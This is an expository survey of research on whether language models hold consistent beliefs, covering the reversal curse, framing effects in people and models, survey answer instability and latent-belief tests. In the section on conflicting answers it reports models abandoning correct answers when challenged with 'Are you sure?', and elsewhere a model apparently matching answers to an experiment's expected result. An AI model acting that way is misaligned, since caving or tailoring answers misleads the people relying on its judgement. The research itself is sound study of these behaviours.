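A newer model may answer a reversed question correctly because it saw the fact in both orders during training, which uses far more text than it did for older models. Experimenters can rule this out by fine-tuning a model on new facts in one order only, and the reversal curse is then as strong as before. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3.5 4B, a small recent model, on facts about parents and children stated in one direction. It then correctly answered 99% to 100% of questions in that direction and 1% to 3% of the reversed ones. However, they limited answers to 32 tokens, which left the model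 almost no room to reason first.

Calderon and colleagues treat these as failures of recall. They conclude that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but, without reasoning, could not recall 25% to 33% of them. To test whether a model has stored a fact, they give it the original Wikipedia text up to the missing item and check whether it can supply that item. Their recall test resembles the consistency criterion, since a model passes only if it is usually right on all four versions of a question, two direct and two reversed.

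The storage test runs only in the direction of the original text. A model that can recall the Boardwalk club when given Oasis, but has stored nothing in the other direction, would pass it. That model might also choose Oasis from a list by checking each band. The results therefore don't show whether the model has stored a link from the club to the band that it often fails to retrieve, or has no such link and needs the list, or its own reasoning, to supply bands it can check.

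### Repair with an identity bridge

Developers can avoid the reversal curse by training on every fact in both orders, but this means rewriting a lot of text. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, propose adding sentences to the training data that contain no new information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". Their explanation of why this could help depends on which solution training tends to find.

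Suppose a model has to learn that Alice's husband is Bob. The table is a simplified version of the weights it needs, and shows how strongly each cue supports each answer.

| | Cue: Alice | Cue: Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Answer: Alice | 1 (identity sentence) | ? |
| Answer: Bob | 1 (the fact) | 1 (identity sentence) |

The training data say nothing about the missing entry, which is the one a reversed question needs. Ma and colleagues build on an earlier proof that, in a one-layer network, training favours the table with the smallest "nuclear norm", a measure of size that is low when the columns repeat one pattern. For a table with two rows and two columns,

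(nuclear norm)² = sum of the squared entries + 2 × |determinant|

If the missing entry is 0, the norm is √(3 + 2) = 2.24. If it is 1, the two columns are identical, the determinant is 0, and the norm falls to √4 = 2. Because a lower norm is better, the model fills in the missing entry with 1. Without the identity sentences, the only fixed entry is the fact itself. The norm is then 1 if the missing entry is 0 and 2 if it is 1, so the entry stays at 0 and the model shows the reversal curse.

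In the filled table, the cue "Bob" supports "Alice" and "Bob" equally. Ma and colleagues' full proof breaks the tie by assuming that the network represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband". Real models sometimes resolve the tie incorrectly and answer that Bob's wife is Bob.

They tested the method on a Llama model with 1 billion weights and 100 invented couples. Plain identity sentences did not work, and the model learned to copy the name in the question instead. They had more success with a roundabout version, "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", and with repeating each fact six times. The model then answered about 50% of reversed questions correctly, compared with almost none after training on the facts alone. Accuracy also depended on the length of the names, from close to 100% for "names" that were single-token numbers to 10% for names of three tokens.

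The truism "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" is relevant to the test because it trains the model to produce "Alice" in answer to a question about a wife. Training on the facts alone never does this.

### Models that fill in blanks

Most language models write from left to right, but masked diffusion models start with blanks and fill them in any order. They are trained to restore randomly hidden words from the words on both sides, and they show the reversal curse much less. Jeon and colleagues trained models on facts from the T-REx dataset, stated in one direction. Two diffusion models answered 81.5% and 35.0% of the reversed questions correctly, while three left-to-right models scored between 0% and 2.8%.

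Hiding "Alice" in "Alice's husband is Bob" trains a model to predict Alice from Bob, but Jeon and colleagues point out that this doesn't fully explain how the model can complete "Bob's wife is ___". The blank comes before "Bob" in the first sentence and after it in the second, and it isn't clear why practice with one should help with the other.

Their answer for a one-layer network is that it stores the link from Bob to Alice without regard to position. The positions of the words affect only how much attention the blank pays to "Bob". The support that "Bob" gives to "Alice" is

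attention to "Bob" × s(Bob → Alice)

and both sentences use the same s(Bob → Alice). Practice with the blank on the left strengthens it, and a blank on the right can then use it, provided that it pays "Bob" enough attention.

One test of this theory used one-layer models that learned pairs of letters in one order only. The model that filled in blanks got 34% to 56% of the reversed pairs right, depending on the length of the sequence, and the left-to-right model got none. The method of encoding position also mattered, as the theory predicts. On sequences of ten, the score fell from 43.1% to 11.5% with a method that mixes position into the stored links, but rose to 99.8% with one that only adds to the attention a fixed adjustment for distance.

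### One fact or two entries

A model that answers in both directions might store the fact once and retrieve it from either end, or store it twice, once for each direction. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) investigated which of these happens in models trained to overcome the reversal curse. They trained a BERT-style model to fill in blanks, and an ordinary left-to-right model on sentences that each came after a copy with some words blanked out.

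In each case the training data included many facts in both directions, so the models could learn that the relations were reversible. It also included some test facts in the forward direction only. Models trained on ordinary next-word prediction still scored near 0% on the reversed test facts. The table shows the scores after each repair, and the results when the program never blanked out A, the first item and the answer to the reversed question.

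| Data | BERT-style | Left-to-right with blanked copies | Either method, A never blanked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The fall to 0% shows that these repairs work only if the model is trained to produce A. Training on many other facts in both directions did not teach it that facts can be reversed.

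Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the network's internal states just before it gave each answer. The states for the forward and reversed versions of a fact were far apart, whereas we might expect them to be close together if the model had one record of the fact. This is weaker evidence against a single record than it looks, because a state just before an answer partly reflects that answer, and the two answers are different. Coda-Forno and colleagues argue that a fact and its reverse should at least be more closely related than two unrelated facts, though they don't require the states to be identical.

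Coda-Forno and colleagues tested this with linear probes, simple classifiers that use the difference between two internal states to predict whether they belong to a fact and its reverse or to two different facts. If the network had a standard way of reversing facts, these differences should share a recognizable pattern. In the left-to-right models, the probes could not distinguish a reversed pair from two unrelated facts. In the BERT-style models, they mainly failed to distinguish a reversed pair from two facts about the same subject. The researchers conclude that both kinds of model store a fact and its reverse as separate entries. They acknowledge, however, that linear probes can detect only straight-line relations between states, so the network might still connect the two directions in a more complicated way.

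This is compatible with Jeon and colleagues' claim that forward and reversed questions share a stored link. In their account, both questions use the link from Bob to Alice, but from different positions in the sentence. The link from Alice to Bob is a separate number, which the network learns when the program hides "Bob". The one-layer theory therefore also has two entries per fact, and it predicts the fall to 0%, because a model that never has to restore "Alice" never strengthens the link from Bob to Alice.

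### Reversal in human memory

People also find some things harder to recall backwards. Most people can recite the alphabet much faster forwards than backwards, and psychologists have repeatedly found that people recall lists less well in reverse order. Berglund and colleagues cite this research but know of no effect in humans as strong as a complete inability to reverse.

Learning that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies* is also more like learning a pair of words than learning a list. In 1962, Solomon Asch and Sheldon Ebenholtz proposed that when people link two words in memory, the link is equally strong in both directions. Michael Kahana pointed out in 2002 that equal average scores in the two directions don't show whether there is one link or two, because two separate links could be equally strong on average.

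Kahana therefore looked at whether people recalled the same pairs in both directions. Suppose they recall 60% of pairs forwards and 60% backwards. If each pair has one shared link, these should be nearly the same pairs, whereas with two independent links only 36% would be recalled in both directions (0.6 × 0.6). He found a strong correlation between forward and backward recall of the same pair, which favours something close to a single link.

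A tester could do the same with a repaired model without access to its weights. If the model stores each fact as two unconnected entries, its accuracy on a fact in one direction should barely predict its accuracy on that fact in the other. The tester would have to allow for some facts being easier in both directions, for example because the names are short.

The comparison is not entirely fair to the models. People in these experiments see both words together and can rehearse them in either order, while a left-to-right model only practises predicting the second from the first. People who practise mostly in one direction can also struggle with the other. Many language learners, for example, understand "grenouille" when they read it but can't produce the French word for "frog".

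### When a reversed question is not a valid inverse

Knowing that Valentina Tereshkova was a cosmonaut gives no reason to answer "Who was a cosmonaut?" with her name in particular, because hundreds of other names are equally good. As Jeon and colleagues note, "A is B" and "B is A" are only shorthand. A fair test needs an inverse relation that follows from what the model learned, as "wife" follows from "husband".

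For open questions, the answer should also be unique. Berglund and colleagues made sure that each invented description applied to only one person. When they asked about real parents ("Name a child of" someone), a celebrity's brother or sister would also be a correct answer, so they allowed ten attempts. Calderon and colleagues used web searches to discard any question with more than one possible answer.

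A model that reversed every statement it learned would do well on tests like those above but reason badly. For example, it would infer from "all vipers are snakes" that all snakes are vipers. Jeon and colleagues say their theory explains how a model can reuse a link in the other direction, but not how it determines when it should.

### Whether a reversal failure counts against belief

One reason to be lenient about failed reversals is that they may not reflect a conflicting belief. GPT-4's reply that it didn't have the information about Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son doesn't contradict its earlier answer, just as "I'm not sure" wouldn't in reply to a paraphrase. A wrong name is harder to excuse, but the fine-tuned GPT-3 gave the right name no higher probability than a random one, so any name it produced was probably a guess rather than a conflicting belief. We usually accept that a language learner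 who can't recall "grenouille" when asked for the French word for "frog" can still believe that "grenouille" means "frog".

However, someone who believes that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies* should expect to see him when told that its composer is coming to town, so the belief involves more than being able to finish a sentence that begins with his name. The language learner has some trace of the French word and would probably recognize it or find it more plausible than a random one. GPT-3 showed no such trace of the name when the question gave only the description. If what it learned affects its answers only when Hawthorne's name comes up, it may be more accurate to say that GPT-3 has learned how to continue sentences about him than that it believes he is the composer.

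Lin and colleagues' multiple-choice results support the lenient side for facts learned name-first. The models could use those facts to answer a reversed question when the right name was among the options, so they had learned more than how to finish one kind of sentence. Philosophers who accept fragmented belief, in which different bodies of information guide a person on different occasions, could say that the models have a belief they can use when they see the name but not when they see only the description.

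A tester can learn more by following a failure with a yes/no question. If a model can't name the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* but answers "yes" to "Did Uriah Hawthorne compose it?" and "no" for other names, it has only failed to recall the name. If it answers "no" for Hawthorne too, but names *Abyssal Melodies* when asked what he composed, it has contradicted itself.

When Lin and colleagues' description-first LLaMA2-13B model had to choose the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* from four names, it wrote that Xavier Pendleton was the composer and chose him. The same model scored 91.0% on open questions about facts of this kind, so it could usually name the right person without any options. Its answer about Pendleton was false and conflicted with what it had learned, and someone who believed that Hawthorne was the composer would have picked him. This is stronger evidence against belief than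 GPT-4's failure to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

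## Framing effects in people and in models

How strongly a model's inconsistency suggests that it doesn't believe its answers depends partly on how consistent people are. The best-known evidence about people comes from framing effects, which are systematic changes in choice or judgement between descriptions meant to convey the same facts. Unlike a consistency test, most of these experiments give each wording to a different group of people and ask what they would choose rather than what they think is true.

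### The disease problem

In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes for fighting a hypothetical disease that would probably kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.

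| Wording | Participants | Chose the sure option | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 152 | 72% | 28% |
| Lives lost | 155 | 22% | 78% |

If saving 200 people means that the other 400 die, both groups faced the same choice. Tversky and Kahneman explained the difference with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and each further life counts for slightly less than the one before. Suppose that x lives count as x^0.88, an exponent they later estimated from choices about money. The two wordings then give

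lives saved: 200^0.88 = 106 for the sure option, ⅓ × 600^0.88 = 93 for the gamble

lives lost: 400^0.88 = 195 for the sure option, ⅔ × 600^0.88 = 186 for the gamble

The sure option saves more in the first wording and costs more in the second, so the preference reverses. (The full theory also adjusts the probabilities.)

In 2014, Richard Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. They found an effect in the same direction but about half as large (0.60 on a standard scale of effect size, compared with 1.13 in the original). If choices centre on 50%, the gap between the two framings is roughly 27 percentage points instead of 50.

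### Unstable answers to surveys

Survey answers also depend on wording. Donald Rugg reported in 1941 that 54% of Americans with an opinion thought the United States should forbid public speeches against democracy, while 75% of a comparable group thought it should not allow them. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked the same questions in national surveys in the 1970s and again found a large gap.

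Hans-Jürgen Hippler and Norbert Schwarz (1986) traced much of the gap to people without strong feelings, who tend to say "no" to both questions. Someone who wants the government neither to ban such speeches nor to endorse them can say "no" twice without contradicting herself. Some models may have done the same when asked whether an act was "right" and whether it was "wrong".

Philip Converse gave a more radical explanation of unstable answers in 1964. He studied Americans who answered the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On one question, about leaving electric power and housing to private business, people's answers correlated only weakly between surveys, but no more weakly over four years than over two. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the correlation should have fallen with time. Converse concluded that fewer than a fifth of them had a stable opinion. The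 rest, he argued, had no attitude to express and answered as if tossing a coin, only because an interviewer had asked.

Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that the same pattern would appear if people had stable opinions and the questions measured them badly. In 2008, Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder averaged people's answers to many questions on one topic, so that the errors would partly cancel, and found much greater stability. If answers to a single question correlate at r between surveys, the average of k similar questions should correlate at

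kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

With r = 0.4 and ten questions, this comes to 0.87.

A rise like this doesn't settle the dispute, because it is also consistent with Converse's account. Suppose 40% of people have a firm opinion and answer every question on the topic to match, while the other 60% toss a coin each time. A single question then correlates at 0.4 and the average of ten at 0.87, as before, because the coin-tossers' averages fall near the middle.

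Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, found that people with weaker party loyalties, who seem less likely to have opinions, answered repeated questions about as reliably as strong partisans did. This favours measurement error over a lack of opinions as the explanation for inconsistent answers, although someone can care little for parties and still have opinions. In one dataset they reanalysed, people who answered the same political questions ten days apart switched sides of the scale in only 8.1% of cases.

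### Two groups or one person

Nobody in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment contradicted herself, because nobody answered both versions. The results do tell us something about individuals. Let a be the share of people who would take the sure option when reading about lives saved and the gamble when reading about lives lost, and let b be the share who would do the opposite. Then

a − b = 72% − 22% = 50%

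so a must be at least 50%. This assumes that each person would always give the same answer to the same wording. If people choose partly at random, the gap only shows that the wording changes their chances of choosing each option. Either way, it tells us what people would have done with the other wording, while a consistency test compares two answers from the same respondent.

Some experimenters have given the same people both wordings. Kahneman and Tversky reported in 1984 that the effect persisted even when people answered both within a few minutes. Keith Stanovich and Richard West (1998) also found the effect in students who answered both, though those who scored higher on tests of cognitive ability were more likely to avoid it. Robyn LeBoeuf and Eldar Shafir (2003) found that people who enjoy thinking hard were no less affected by the first wording they read. They were more likely than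 others to repeat their choice when they saw the second wording, so part of their consistency may have come from noticing the similarity rather than from a preference they already had.

Giving people both wordings doesn't show that they are inconsistent if the topics differ. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) had 198 students make four choices, two about gains (a disease outbreak and a reserve fund) and two about losses (storm damage and a wildfire). When students had read little or no extra information, they took the sure option 69% of the time for gains and 49% for losses. But a student can play safe with human lives and gamble with municipal equipment without being inconsistent. The gain questions also came first, so the students may have been more tired when they reached the losses.

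Models are easier to test properly, because an experimenter can give one model both wordings of the same problem in separate conversations.

### Changed choices and changed beliefs

According to prospect theory, a person's choice between two programmes can depend on whether she reads that 200 people will live or that 400 will die under the first, even if she believes both throughout. Her beliefs about the facts can therefore stay consistent when her preferences change. A tester could check this by asking how many people will die under the first programme. If a respondent says 400 after either wording, the framing effect is no evidence that it lacks a belief about the number of deaths.

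Wording can also change answers that can be judged true or false. *More or Less Wrong* (Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi, 2025) tested six models on 300 problems that each compared two people, for example by the time they spent on home maintenance. The models had to work out whether the second person's total was more than, less than or equal to the first's. Some prompts included the word "more", "less" or "equal" as a cue.

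For each possible answer, Shafiei and colleagues measured how often a model gave it on problems where it was wrong. Without a cue, the rate for "more" ranged from 26% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 93% for the smallest Qwen model. The models rarely answered "equal" wrongly without a cue, but a cue containing "equal" raised that rate to as much as 94%. Some cues, such as "Person A often spends more", went beyond rewording the question by making a claim that a reader might take as evidence. The models made fewer errors when they reasoned before answering, which suggests that many of the errors were slips in calculation.

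### Whether the two wordings mean the same

A framing effect is a failure of consistency only if the two wordings are equivalent. David Mandel (2014) asked people how they understood sure options like the one in the disease problem, and most took "200 will be saved" to mean at least 200. If they read "400 will die" in the same way, the sure programme saves 200 or more people in one version and 200 or fewer in the other, while the gamble saves 200 on average in both. It is then sensible to choose the sure programme in the first version and the gamble in the second. When Mandel added "exactly" to the numbers, the framing effect disappeared.

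Christina Chick, Valerie Reyna and Jonathan Corbin tested this objection in 2016. They used instructions, examples and quizzes to teach people that anyone the sure option didn't mention would suffer the opposite fate. Those who understood this still showed a clear framing effect. The "at least" reading may account for part of the 50-point gap, but people can show the effect without it.

Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie (2006) raised a different objection, that a speaker's choice between two logically equivalent descriptions can convey further information. People tend to call a glass "half empty" if it used to be full, so a listener can reasonably infer that someone has been drinking from it. Likewise, an official who says that a programme will save 200 people may seem to recommend it. A model trained on human text could have learned to make the same inference. One test would be to tell the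 respondent that a coin toss decided the wording. If the framing effect remained, it would be hard to attribute to what the speaker seemed to imply.

Doubts about whether two prompts are equivalent weaken the evidence for one of the largest framing effects in models. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, gave 82 models two versions of an imaginary vote by all of humanity. In the first, anyone who chooses option A survives, and anyone who chooses option B dies if fewer than half of people choose B. In the second, those who choose B die if more than half choose A, and everyone survives if more than half choose B. The models chose B in 4.3% of answers to the first version and 68.8% of answers to the second.

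The two versions don't contain the same information, although Wang and Zhang call them logically equivalent. The first omits what happens if B gets at least half the votes, and they assume in their table of outcomes that everyone then survives. The first version therefore gives a model no stated reason to choose B, whereas the second describes a way to save everyone. Some of the 64.5-point difference may still be a framing effect.

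### Models on the disease problem

In an early study, Lindia Tjuatja and colleagues (2024) tested nine models on survey questions with known wording effects, including pairs with "forbid" and "allow". The models generally did not reproduce the human pattern. They also changed their answers after alterations that make little difference to people, such as typing errors. The models are now old, but the comparison with typing errors is still useful, because a model that changes its answers after any small alteration may not be particularly sensitive to the frame. Another possible cause of changed answers is the order of the options. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reused these questions on three somewhat newer models, and each picked the first option 77% to 79% of the time, compared with about 37% expected by chance.

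Chandramouli and Gernand ran a closer equivalent of Tversky and Kahneman's experiment. They gave six models the outbreak, fund, storm and wildfire problems in both gain and loss wording, asking each question in a new conversation. The models answered without reasoning first. The table shows how often they took the sure option, over 120 answers for each wording. The last column gives the gap after the models read four cards with more information about the options.

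| Model | Gain wording | Loss wording | Gap in points | Gap after four cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 7 |

All six models erred in the same direction as people, and without cards their gaps ranged from about the size in Klein's replication to well above Tversky and Kahneman's 50 points. Across three wordings of the problems that kept the same frame, the gap also varied by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. Two studies of the same model could therefore report very different framing effects because they chose different paraphrases.

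The cards reduced most of the gaps. Some cards described outcomes as lives or property saved and others described them as lost, so a model could see both wordings before it chose. But most of the added details also counted against the gamble, and Chandramouli and Gernand acknowledge that the cards may simply have pushed the models towards the sure option. Nearly all of the remaining gap for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o came from one sentence, "400 people will die for certain". The researchers suggest that these two models may have responded to the mention of deaths or recognized a famous problem.

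Models that reason first seem much less susceptible. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models with 360 people and found that gain and loss wording hardly affected the reasoning models, while it affected conversational models more than people. However, their measure suggests that they tested something other than a change of description. It is

frame consistency = 1 − average of |P(gain) − (1 − P(loss))|

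where P is the probability of choosing a given option. A model gets a perfect score if it chooses an option 80% of the time in the gain version and 20% in the loss version. This makes sense if the loss version turns a chance of *winning* $100 into a chance of *losing* $100, because the better bet then becomes the worse one. But these are different outcomes, while the disease problem describes one set of outcomes in two ways. We can't assume that the reasoning models would be equally steady on the disease problem.

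### Why the models change their answers

Models may show the human pattern because their training data describes it. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) gave the disease problem to gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. When the problem was presented as a routine task, the model almost always took the sure option, with a gap of 2 percentage points between the gain and loss versions. When the prompt named the psychological effect under study, the model took the sure option 99.4% of the time for gains and 37.5% for losses, a gap of 62 points. An invented problem about logistics produced a gap of 79 points, so the model was not just repeating the published percentages. It may have matched its answers to the result expected of a framing experiment.

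Bose tested only one model on this task, with one familiar and one invented problem. The six models in Chandramouli and Gernand's study showed large gaps without any mention of an experiment, including on less familiar topics such as wildfires. The models may still have recognized the structure of the problem, or learned the pattern from how people write about gains and losses. Neither study can show that a model weighs losses the way prospect theory says people do.

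*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) reports results that make a general tendency to take risks to avoid losses a less likely explanation for the framing effects in a model called Jev. Jev chose the certain outcome in all 500 answers to a gain wording and in 485 of 500 answers to the loss wording, so its choices hardly changed. But the probability it gave the risky option was 34 points higher with the loss wording. In an edited version of the problem, the loss wording lowered this probability by about 11 points. Such a tendency should have raised the probability in both versions.

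Outright reversals can be rare when models are free to express uncertainty. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) asked seven models for advice on high-stakes questions that stated a probability as either a gain or a loss. The recommendation changed with the wording in 2,153 of 6,644 cases (32%), but 98.1% of these changes were to or from "uncertain". Only about 41, or 0.6% of all cases, were between "yes" and "no". In the most common change, a model was uncertain under the gain wording and said "no" under the loss wording, which a modest shift in its assessment of the risk could explain. In a matched comparison, converting the probabilities to a standard form first reduced the share of recommendations that changed from 34% to 7%.

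### Naming an option and negating it

A question can also favour an answer just by mentioning it. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions about law, medicine and finance. The questions mentioned both right and wrong options, each in a plain and a negated form. In one case, a user wants to sue a shop that has closed and asks whom to name in the claim. The right category is "courts", and "consumer" is a tempting wrong one. The last two columns below show what two simple biases would produce.

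| Question | Right answer | Always says "yes" | Always favours the named category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this a courts question? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| This is not a courts question, correct? | No | Yes | No |
| Is this a consumer question? | No | Yes | Yes |
| This is not a consumer question, correct? | Yes | Yes | No |

A model with either bias answers two of the four questions correctly, but which two depends on the bias. A tester who asked only the plain questions couldn't distinguish the biases, because both produce "yes" every time. In Kim and colleagues' example, the model answers "yes" to all four.

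Nine open models with 3.8 to 70 billion weights had average accuracies between 52.4% and 61.0% on the yes/no questions, where always answering "yes" would score 50%. Most models did better when the right answer was "yes", another sign of yes-bias. No model correctly answered all the yes/no questions about any single case.

That last result sounds worse than it is, because each case came with about 63 yes/no questions. A model that was right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 63 right in only 4% of cases. Some of the intended answers are also debatable. For example, the intended answer is "no" when a model is asked whether this is a courts question "based on the user's dissatisfaction" with the shop, even though it is a courts question. A bare "no" to "This is not a courts question, correct?" is ambiguous, as answers to negative questions often are.

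The multiple-choice results avoid that ambiguity and show more clearly how naming an option affects the answer. Mistral 7B was right 87.9% of the time when the question mentioned the right option without giving a reason for it, and 27.5% of the time when the question mentioned a wrong option. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 67.3% and 61.0%. Kim and colleagues also found that larger models within each family generally did better on questions that named a wrong option.

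Kim and colleagues distinguish this effect from sycophancy, the tendency of models to defer to a user's opinions or give way when the user objects. Their users never object to an answer, but some of their questions take the form "This is A, right?", which suggests that the user believes A. A question like "Is this a courts question?" puts much less social pressure on the model, so a tester who wants to isolate the effect of naming an option should use questions of that kind.

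### Simulated respondents

Researchers also use models to predict how members of the public would answer a survey. In a simulation published in November 2026, Bang and colleagues gave each model a description of a person, such as a 45-year-old man who is a strong Republican, and asked it to answer as that person. They also showed some of the simulated people short news-style messages about topics such as crime or health care, to see how much the messages changed their views on federal spending.

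In the original experiment, messages on a topic shifted people's views about it by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, a very small effect. People simulated by Qwen3.8-27B shifted by 0.64 and those simulated by Gemma 4 by 0.45. Giving the simulated people more individual opinions reduced these shifts, but the shifts were still several times larger than those of real people.

The simulation shows that the models exaggerate how much a news story changes people's minds. It doesn't show that Qwen is six times as easy to sway as a person, mainly because Qwen was giving the answers it expected from the people it simulated, not its own. A novelist can likewise make her characters too gullible without being gullible herself. The messages also added information and emphasis, so they were not equivalent wordings of one question. The simulation is therefore weak evidence about how stable the models'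 own answers are.

### Two conflicting answers side by side

People can respond to an apparent inconsistency without anyone pointing it out. In a 1948 American survey, 37% of people said they would let Communist reporters into the United States when interviewers asked about this first. The figure was 73% when interviewers first asked whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters. With both questions in mind, many people evidently felt they should treat the two countries alike.

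The framing effect in the disease problem is harder to overcome, because people can recognize that their answers conflict and still be unable to resolve the conflict. Kahneman and Tversky reported that people were typically puzzled when shown their conflicting answers. Even after rereading both versions, they still wanted the sure option in the version about lives saved and the gamble in the version about lives lost, but they also wanted to be consistent.

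In a study of choices between lotteries, Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck (2022) found that people often resolved such conflicts. They first asked participants which rules of consistent choice they wanted to follow, then showed them where their choices had broken those rules. Many participants changed their choices to fit the rules. The researchers also offered rules that participants had no good reason to accept. Participants rarely adopted these, which suggests that they weren't just agreeing with the experimenters.

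With models, giving way is a more serious worry. Philippe Laban and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question and then challenged them with remarks such as "Are you sure?" The models changed their answers 46% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by 17 points. If a is the initial accuracy, w the share of wrong answers that a model corrects and r the share of right answers that it abandons, then

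change in accuracy = (1 − a)w − ar

On questions with two options, a model that started at 70% accuracy and changed 46% of both its right and its wrong answers would lose 18 points. The observed fall is about what we would expect if the challenges made models change their answers without helping them find their mistakes. These models are three years old, and newer ones may change their answers less often when challenged.

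A challenge like "Are you sure?" doesn't show the model a contradiction, though. Niels Mündler and colleagues (2023) came closer by giving ChatGPT pairs of sentences, many of which contradicted each other, and asking it to identify the contradictions. It scored about 80% on a measure that penalizes both missed contradictions and false alarms. They also had it revise its own texts to remove contradictions, but a model can do this by deleting the disputed claim, without revealing which claim, if either, it accepts.

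Chandramouli and Gernand, Wang and Zhang, and Kim and colleagues put each wording in a separate conversation and did not then show the model both of its answers. A tester could add this step:

1. Give the model both wordings in separate conversations and keep the cases where its answers conflict.
2. In a new conversation, show it both questions and both answers. Ask whether the answers are compatible and what it would answer now. Present the two in the opposite order half the time.
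3. As a control, show it two answers that *are* compatible and tell it that they conflict.

A model that only yields to pressure would revise its answers in the control too, while one that recognizes real conflicts would keep the compatible answers and explain why they fit together. If the second model also settled on the same answer regardless of the order in which it saw the conflicting ones, that would be good evidence of correction. For a factual question, the tester can also check whether the answer it settles on is true. The disease problem has no correct choice, so the evidence there has to come from the control and the order of presentation.

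Such a correction normally lasts only as long as the conversation, because the model's weights don't change. If the tester asks about lives lost in a new conversation, the model will probably choose the gamble again. A person who did this after agreeing that the two versions were equivalent would seem not to have understood why. The model has no record of having agreed, so its choice is much weaker evidence that the correction was superficial.

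## Testing whether one hidden belief explains many answers

Counting contradictions measures how often a model's answers conflict, but not whether a single belief explains them. To test this, Smolin and Wilder use some of a model's answers about a case to estimate its latent belief, an unobserved degree of belief, and then check whether that estimate predicts the model's other answers. Two answers can conflict and still pass this test if the same estimate predicts both.

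### Sixteen questions about one patient

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three domains.

| Domain | What the model reads | What it has to judge | One of the decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | A patient's profile from a US health survey | Whether the patient has chronic kidney disease | Whether to screen the patient |
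| Werewolf, a game of hidden roles | The transcript of a game so far | Whether a certain player is a werewolf | Whether to vote that player out |
| Social science | The materials for two versions of a survey experiment | Whether version A produced a higher average response than version B | Which version to test next |

Each case came with 16 prompts. Three required the model to estimate how likely the unknown fact was, one as a number, one on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one as a choice among five ranges. The other 13 required a decision. Every prompt repeated the full description of the case, and the model answered each one once, at a temperature of 1.

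### From a belief to an answer

Let z be the latent belief, a number between 0 and 1. For a yes/no decision j, Smolin and Wilder assume that

logit P("yes" to j) = αⱼ + βⱼ × logit(z)

where logit(p) = ln[p / (1 − p)], which is 0 at 50%, negative below it and positive above it. αⱼ is how readily the model says "yes" to question j in general, and βⱼ is how sharply its answer depends on its belief. The numerical probability that the model states fixes the scale, because they assume that these statements scatter around z.

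They also require βⱼ to be positive, which makes the relation monotone, so a stronger belief that the patient is ill always makes the model more likely to recommend screening. Without a restriction of this sort, any set of answers would pass the test. Thirteen yes/no answers can form 8,192 patterns, and a tester could give each pattern its own value of z and reconstruct every decision from it, even if z had nothing to do with belief.

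Smolin and Wilder estimated α, β and the other constants on about four-fifths of the cases. On the rest, they inferred z from the three likelihood answers and predicted the 13 decisions, then did the reverse.

### How well one number predicts the rest

They scored the predictions by concordance. This is how often the predictions correctly rank two patients to whom the model responded differently, for example by recommending screening for only one of them. Guessing would score 0.5, and predictions for the more capable models scored about 0.8 to 0.95. For these models, the predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in answers (R²).

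Less capable models scored much lower. Their answers still tended to rise with z, but weakly and noisily. The study left out any case in which a model gave at least one unreadable answer, which removed 37% of the Werewolf games for Llama 3.1 70B.

A tester doesn't always need all 16 answers. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the improvement over chance that all the other answers gave together. For example, if the other answers gave a concordance of 0.90 and the stated probability gave 0.87, the share would be 0.37 / 0.40, or about 93%, since chance is 0.50. This partly supports relying on a single verbal report, at least when a strong model is asked for a number.

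### One belief, different thresholds

Twelve of the decisions form sets of three that should all have the same answer. One set asks the model to

- screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3%;
- accept or decline a bet that gains 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise;
- decide whether to screen, if missing a sick patient costs twice as much as screening a healthy one.

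Let p be the probability of disease. The bet gains 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 points on average, which is positive if p is above 1/3. The expected loss is 2p without screening and 1 − p with screening, so screening has the smaller expected loss if p is above 1/3. In general, odds of r to 1 correspond to a threshold of 1/(r + 1). The other sets use thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%.

The strongest models came closest to these thresholds. Weaker ones often accepted the bet only at a higher probability. Smolin and Wilder point out that dislike of risk could justify this.

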